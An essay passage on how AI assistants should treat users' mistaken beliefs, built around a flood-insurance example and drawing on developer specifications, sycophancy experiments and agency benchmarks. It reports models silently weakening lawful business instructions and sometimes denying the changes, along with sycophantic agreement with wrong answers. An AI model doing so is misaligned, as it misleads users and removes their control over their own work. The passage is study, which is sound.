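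The spectators' attitudes do matter for k, the harm of overriding in itself, because k includes the user's lost trust and control. If users feel as the spectators did, an assistant that overrides them will often cause that harm. But people who refuse to override a stranger may not mind being overridden themselves. The spectators' decisions don't show whether a worker would have been glad of the 4 dollars or annoyed at losing the choice.

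### Accepting help from a machine

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study in which 305 participants responded to AI assistants that took different degrees of initiative across 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted milder steering, which the study calls soft paternalism, but consistently resisted fully autonomous action.

They resisted the assistant acting on its own even though they didn't always think it reduced their autonomy, so loss of control is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may also expect the assistant to make errors, or dislike finding out afterwards what it has done. A designer could address the first worry by making the assistant more accurate and the second by having it report what it does, but neither would satisfy someone who wants to make the decision themselves.

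The pattern resembles the American experiment, but acting autonomously isn't the same as overriding the user. An assistant acts autonomously without overriding the user if it submits the flood form exactly as asked, without stopping for confirmation. It can also override the user without taking any action, by refusing to submit the form. Resistance to autonomous action is therefore a reason for assistants to check before they act, whether or not the user has made a mistake.

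A more direct test would put an AI in the spectator's place. Researchers could tell some workers that a person had given them the odds or removed their choice, tell others that an AI had done it, and ask both groups whether they accepted the intervention. They could also let workers hand the choice to an AI that knows the correct odds, to see how many would want it to choose what they would choose if they knew the odds themselves. The test would be most useful if it included workers who hear the correct odds, don't believe them, and still ask for the gamble, because telling them the odds has already failed and the AI can only give them the gamble or override their choice.

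## How present assistants treat users' false beliefs

Companies that release AI assistants have had to decide how their models should respond to mistaken requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing the behavior they want and use them in training.

### What the developers ask for

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. They distinguish a user's *immediate desires*, or what the user asks for, from the *final goals* behind the request. This is close to the distinction between derived and basic preferences. In one example, a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a program. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If the user wants the first bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns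 but should try to fix it the user's way.

Askell and colleagues base this last rule on the user's right to make decisions within their own life. Buying flood cover is such a decision, so Claude should mention the 1% figure and, if the user still declines, submit the form without the cover. They also want Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest. This justifies raising a risk the user hasn't asked about, but not spending the user's money to insure against it.

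Claude should also interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. This allows small corrections. If the user types last year's date on the insurance form, Claude can reasonably assume they meant this year's. But it can't reasonably assume they want the flood cover, because they mentioned it and declined it.

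OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that organizes the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

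*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that bears most directly on the flood form. OpenAI thinks a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they didn't foresee, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can help someone consider whether they will regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

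These rules are about what a model should do, not what is better for the user, but each gives more weight to either the actual-choice or the belief-corrected standard:

| Rule | In the flood example | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude voices its concerns, then does the task the user's way | Mention the 1%, then submit the form as asked | Actual choice, after informing |
| Claude points out other problems without necessarily fixing them | Mention an error elsewhere on the form | Corrected choice for advice, mostly actual choice for actions |
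| Claude considers long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | Bring up the camera equipment in the cellar | Corrected choice, but only for advice |
| GPT checks when the user might not endorse a request on reflection | Ask about the flood estimate before submitting | Corrected choice for when to ask, actual choice for what to do |
| GPT does not treat a predicted decision as a real one | Don't buy the cover because the user would want it | Actual choice |

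Both companies mostly use the belief-corrected standard to decide what to tell the user, and the actual-choice standard to decide what to do. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's position as saying that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots, then let them go ahead.

The rules are harder to apply when the assistant can't reach the user. The traveler who declined flood cover had misremembered the insurer's letter, and had said they would buy the cover if the chance of a flood were 1%. If the assistant buys it while they are on the plane, it is acting on a prediction, which OpenAI's last rule seems to forbid. But Mowshowitz also reports that GPT should follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and consider other evidence about what the person wants. The traveler's remark about 1% is strong evidence, and an assistant could reasonably treat it as part of the instruction.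 Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are too obvious to help with difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of them, since a reminder is little trouble and the user can still send the email.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, though they accept that judgment makes a model less predictable. This unpredictability is a drawback for the traveler, who would like to know before boarding what the assistant will do.

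OpenAI also has a rule about controlling and reporting the side effects of a model's actions. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision moved it to a level where users can override it. A user could therefore agree in advance to unreported side effects, but would then lack the information needed to object later.

These documents describe what the companies intend, but models don't always behave that way. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a similar warning about its models. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy.

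### Sycophancy is different from honoring a choice

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes, often at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes several measurements of it. Wang and colleagues found that when a user wrote "I believe the answer is X" and X was wrong, models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across model families. Fanous and colleagues tested models on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, a model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed.

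An assistant can honor a choice without being sycophantic, because sycophancy concerns what it tells the user rather than what it does with the request. If a user asks it to decline flood cover because they think the chance of a flood is 0.1%, the assistant can tell them the chance is 1%, explain why, and then decline the cover as asked. It could also be sycophantic and still override the user, by agreeing that 0.1% sounds right and then secretly buying the cover.

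It is worse for an assistant to endorse a user's false belief and comply than to comply without comment. A user who is told that 0.1% sounds right seems to have a second opinion in their favor, and may stop looking for better information. Sycophancy also weakens the case for deferring to users who have discussed a decision with the assistant. That case is strong when the user has heard and weighed the facts. If the assistant only repeated the user's view, the user's final decision is no better informed than their first request, although the conversation makes it look better informed.

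An assistant trained to avoid sycophancy could make the opposite mistake and treat every disagreement as a reason not to comply. A user who hears about the 1% and says no has given the assistant an instruction, which it can follow without pretending to agree.

### One-sided advice that still helped

Sycophantic advice may still contain something useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested its effect on 1,500 people with 30 decision tasks, including choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much money to give someone else. Each person did ten tasks. In each one, they read about a decision, said which way they were leaning, and then made a final choice. They talked to a chatbot before only some of their final choices.

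The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and overall it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It also tended to flatter people in all 30 tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured *polarization* as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. This difference shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary. It would have grown if the chatbot had pushed people further the way they were leaning. Of 249 social and computer scientists whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% thought the chatbot would increase polarization.

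The likely explanation is that even one-sided advice told people things they hadn't considered. A user leaning against buying flood insurance might hear three arguments for declining it and one for buying it. If they had already thought of the first three, the only new information would be the argument for buying, that the house is in a 1% flood zone.

Less polarized choices aren't always better. Suppose one user would pay 60 for flood cover and another would pay 900, and after talking to an assistant they would pay 200 and 760. Polarization falls by the same amount whatever the chance of a flood. If that chance is 1% at both houses, the cover is worth 600 to each user, and both have moved closer to the right figure. If it is 0.1%, the cover is worth 60, and the first user has moved away from the right figure.

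In tasks that had a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann measured accuracy and found that the chatbot improved it by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 55th. In tasks that depended on personal preferences, participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. This is weaker evidence of a benefit, since people can be confident and still be wrong.

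A second version of the chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning. This version reduced polarization less, and choices were not significantly more or less polarized than when people had no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore did affect people, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed its effect.

Companies might still make their models more sycophantic if users liked it, but participants in this experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which people instead rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as people want. They also sent their participants'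 standard opening messages to 54 other models, and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as average and that newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

The participants had only just read about each decision, so most were probably not very attached to their first leaning. A user who has just bought a house by the river might make more use of the supporting arguments than they did.

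### How true statements can mislead

Even when everything an assistant says is true, it can make a false belief stronger. Batista and Griffiths explain how with a model of a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule:

1. The user has some initial evidence d₀ and forms a hypothesis h*.
2. They tell the assistant about h* and ask for more evidence.
3. A neutral assistant would pick its next example d₁ from everything that is true. A sycophantic one picks an example that fits h*.
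4. The user doesn't know how the assistant picked the example, so they treat it as independent evidence and become more confident in h*.

If people start with hypotheses in proportion to how probable the evidence makes them, then on average the sycophantic examples teach them nothing:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

A number puzzle shows how this can be true even though individual users become more confident. Someone sees the sequence 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind it. Suppose only two rules are possible, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any three even numbers", and both are equally likely. Suppose also that 10 sequences fit the first rule and 100 fit the second, including those 10.

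A user who guesses the first rule gets an example that fits it, such as 8-10-12. This example has a 1 in 10 chance under the first rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the second, so the user's confidence in the first rule rises from 50% to 91%, and then to 99% after another example like it. If the second rule is the real one, the user is now almost certain of a false rule, even though every example was a true instance of the real one.

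A user who guesses the second rule gets one of the 100 sequences at random. Nine times in ten, that sequence doesn't go up by two, which rules out the first rule. Averaged over both kinds of user, the probability of the first rule after one example is still 50%.

Batista and Griffiths ran a version of this puzzle with 557 people, who each saw three sequences and stated a guess after each one. The real rule was that all three numbers were even. GPT-5.1 ran the game, and the researchers varied its instructions:

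| How the chatbot chose or presented sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Sequences that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic praise, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses, and it raised people's confidence by a similar amount. Every group used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether people would have done better alone. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people with and without a chatbot, so their experiment is the better guide to whether a conversation helps overall. The puzzle experiment better shows what goes wrong when a chatbot picks evidence to fit the user's guess.

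The same thing can happen with floods. Suppose a user thinks a river's yearly chance of flooding is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and asks about its history. The assistant lists 100 years without a flood and leaves out the one year with one. Everything it says is true, but a user who takes the list for the full record will now put the probability of the 0.1% figure at about 71%. With the flood year included, they would put it at about 20%.

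An assistant should choose what to tell the user in the same way whatever the user believes. This is a better remedy than looking for evidence against the belief. In the puzzle, people who saw contradicting sequences found the rule less than half as often as people who saw random ones. A contradicting sequence shows that a guess is wrong but doesn't necessarily point to the right answer. In the flood case, the assistant should give the whole record, because leaving out the dry years to make the risk more vivid would be as misleading as leaving out the flood.

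Assistants can change people's minds. *HumanAgencyBench* cites research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Conlon and Schwardmann count that research as evidence that developers can make AI persuasive, and a persuasive assistant could also talk people out of true beliefs. So if the user asks for the flood cover after hearing the assistant's case, their agreement doesn't show that the assistant's estimate was right.

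### Correcting users and accepting odd preferences

HumanAgencyBench covers behavior closer to the developers' rules. Sturgeon and colleagues, who built it, used one model to write 500 test messages for each of six kinds of behavior and another to grade the responses of 20 assistants. Each response started with ten points and lost some for each fault, so a score of 30% doesn't mean an assistant behaved well in 30% of cases. The assistants date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

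Three of the tests concern correcting users, accepting their values and leaving important decisions to them:

| Average score | Corrects misinformation | Accepts unconventional values | Leaves important decisions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 assistants | 30.7% | 41.6% | 38.7% |
| Anthropic | 34.8% | 23.3% | 60.7% |
| Meta | 25.9% | 56.2% | 30.3% |
| xAI | 34.3% | 50.2% | 21.4% |

In the misinformation test, the user writes a paragraph of factual claims, one of them false, and makes no specific request. Assistants typically neither mentioned the false claim nor repeated it. This is close to silent compliance. The assistant doesn't endorse the error, so this isn't strictly sycophancy, but the user still believes the claim afterwards.

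A low score on this test is a problem for the user's choices only if the error is relevant to those choices. The messages contain no request, so the test can't measure whether assistants are better at noticing errors when a choice depends on them.

The test of unconventional values is more relevant to telling a false belief from an unusual preference. The user describes an odd priority, such as caring about numbers that read the same in both directions, and must choose between it and something like money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the priority and badly if it steers the user toward the money. Anthropic's models did worst on this test, although they did best at leaving important decisions to users and about as well as any at correcting misinformation.

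That combination would be bad for the user who knows the flood risk but dislikes insurers. An assistant could give them the correct figure, leave the decision to them, and still keep bringing up the expected saving as if they had overlooked it. Assistants that score well on this test could have the opposite weakness and accept a user's stated reason without noticing that it rests on a mistake.

These assistants rarely asked questions, though asking would often have shown them which kind of user they had. In a separate test, the user left out information the assistant needed, and the average score for asking about it was 12.8%. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the message, even a request to be a helpful assistant. A rule that a model should check with its user will have little effect if a few extra words can stop it from asking.

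Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade some of the responses. The grading model's scores agreed with the people's average scores better than individual people's scores agreed with one another. This suggests that the model graded reasonably well, but also that people differ a good deal over what counts as supporting a user's agency.

### Users who want the assistant to decide

In the test of important decisions, the user asks the assistant to make a major life choice, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. Early versions were too easy because assistants always left the decision to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons to let the assistant decide, such as the user being under stress. Assistants then typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. OpenAI's models averaged 21.2% on this test, ranging from 2.1%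 for GPT-4.1 Mini to 48.8% for o3.

These users have also chosen something, which is to have the assistant decide. Under the actual-choice standard, the assistant should decide for them, yet it loses points on the benchmark for doing so. Sturgeon and colleagues justify this by noting that the decisions are important and that the assistant knows very little about the user's life.

Their second reason makes this a case of false belief. Someone who asks an assistant whether to quit their job after a single message may think it knows enough to answer well. If they would rather decide for themselves once they realized how little it had to go on, the belief-corrected standard supports leaving the decision to them. The assistant can explain what it doesn't know and ask about it. But another user may understand the assistant's limits and still want an answer, because they have been going back and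 forth for months and would welcome any decision. That user isn't mistaken about the assistant, so refusing to answer would override their choice.

The decision about flood cover is easier to hand over to the assistant. If the user says "you decide, I'll go with whatever you think", the assistant knows the price, the size of the loss and its own estimate of the risk. It could buy the cover and report that it did so because it estimated the chance of a flood at 1%. This wouldn't be substituting its judgment for the user's, because the user asked it to choose. The assistant would still do better to mention the estimate before buying, in case the user knows something about the river.

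### Changing the work without saying so

Both companies want their models to be honest, and Anthropic wants Claude to point out problems and then respect the user's decision. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, found that models sometimes neither point out the problem nor respect the decision. He gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting already negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. A model passed if it wrote what the user asked for or clearly separated its suggested changes from the main draft. It failed if it weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user.

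| Model | Tasks in which it silently changed the instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The difference was large in several subject areas. In finance and wealth management, the two Claude models changed the instructions in 65.4% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the other models.

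These tasks didn't involve false beliefs, and many of them affected other people. A model may soften a personnel policy to protect the employees rather than the user, so the figures measure secret substitution rather than paternalism. Secret substitution is hard to defend whether it is meant to protect the user or someone else. A model can note an objection to a payment term next to the draft. If it changes the term without telling the user, the user may send the other side an offer that they never meant to make.

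AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of these changes, over four turns each. The models admitted substituting their own judgment in 75.4% of cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept their caveats in 20.0%. Users can therefore usually get the model to admit a change by asking, but they first need a reason to suspect one. At the rates AlShikh found for Claude, they would benefit from comparing every draft with their original instructions.
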